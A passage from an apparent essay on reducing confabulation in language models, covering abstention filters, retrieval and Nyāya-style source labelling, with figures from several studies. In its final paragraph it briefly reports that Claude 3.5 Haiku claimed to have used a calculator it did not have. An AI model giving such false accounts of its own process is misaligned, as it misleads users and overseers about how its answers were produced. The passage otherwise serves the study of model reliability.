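| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

Raising the filter's threshold always reduces the number of answers, because an ordinary program applies the rule. But the program depends on accurate probabilities. When Moon set up the filter with questions from TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, a different set of factual questions, the filter scored worse at a 75% threshold than abstaining every time would have.

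Terven and colleagues improved on this kind of filter by training a separate copy of the model to judge 8,000 answers as right or wrong. On TriviaQA, the share of questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while errors among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The system therefore gave about as many wrong answers as before, 4.5% of all questions, and many more right ones, 26.4% instead of 15.6%. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, it still did worse than a system that never answers.

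The filter can also take internal activity as its input. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* used the contributions of the components involved in the decision to answer, and its small trained classifier chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the models' own preferences. Most of the gain came from fewer wrongful abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of the answerable questions. The published averages imply that wrongful answers fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5% of the unanswerable ones. On two new sets of questions, the overall gain was 6.9 points. The study did not test ordinary missing facts, such as a birthday.

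All three filters suggest that models have more information about their own reliability than they express in their answers. This only partly supports the testimonial framing, because the information often stops being useful when the questions change.

### Looking up the fact

A model can avoid giving a false birthday by abstaining, but it needs a source that contains the date to give the right one. Reynolds predicts that a model relying on its training text will reproduce the general patterns of a field better than its exact quotations, reference numbers and lists of authors. Retrieval should therefore help particularly with those exact details. Invented court cases fit the prediction about general patterns, since they usually name plausible parties and a real court.

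Search works if it finds a document with the answer and the model reads it correctly. If it finds no such document, the model has to detect that the answer is missing. When the documents lacked the answer, models still gave an unqualified one 3.4% of the time with Şenol and colleagues' short documents and about a quarter of the time with Roig's much longer ones. If search failed to find the answer to one question in five, the first rate would produce fewer than one false answer per hundred questions and the second about five.

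We know less about how much search reduces confabulation in the chatbots people now use. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made fewer false statements than its predecessors, but all of the models had web access, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of search. Şenol and colleagues did not let their models search, and Kim and colleagues tested methods from research papers. A direct test would give the same chatbot the same questions with search on and off, and count persistent and recoverable errors separately. It would also have to count new errors that search introduces, as when Google's AI Overview repeated the April Fool's story about bees.

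### Making the model name its source

Nyāya epistemology suggests another remedy, which is to make a model name the source of knowledge behind each claim. The model might then be less likely to assert a claim that has no source. Partly with this aim, Sathish trained a small model on logic puzzles solved in Nyāya form. Each solution first identified what was in doubt and named the sources of evidence. It then gave an argument, tested the conclusion by supposing the opposite, checked for fallacies, and separated what was established from what was still a hypothesis.

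The trained model's perfect score on ten test puzzles doesn't show that labelling sources helped. In a direct comparison, the original model and the trained one each solved four of the ten. That comparison is inconclusive because the evaluation cut their answers short, which may have hidden a benefit. The trained model also followed the full format in only four of its ten complete answers, and one of its most common faults was leaving out the check for fallacies.

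A better test would use questions about missing facts, where a truthful source label would sometimes have to be "none". But the model could get the label wrong too. Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used a calculator when it had none, and a model that invents a birthday could just as easily attribute it to testimony. On Reynolds's account, the label would become useful once something outside the model checked it, such as a program that searched the named source for the date.
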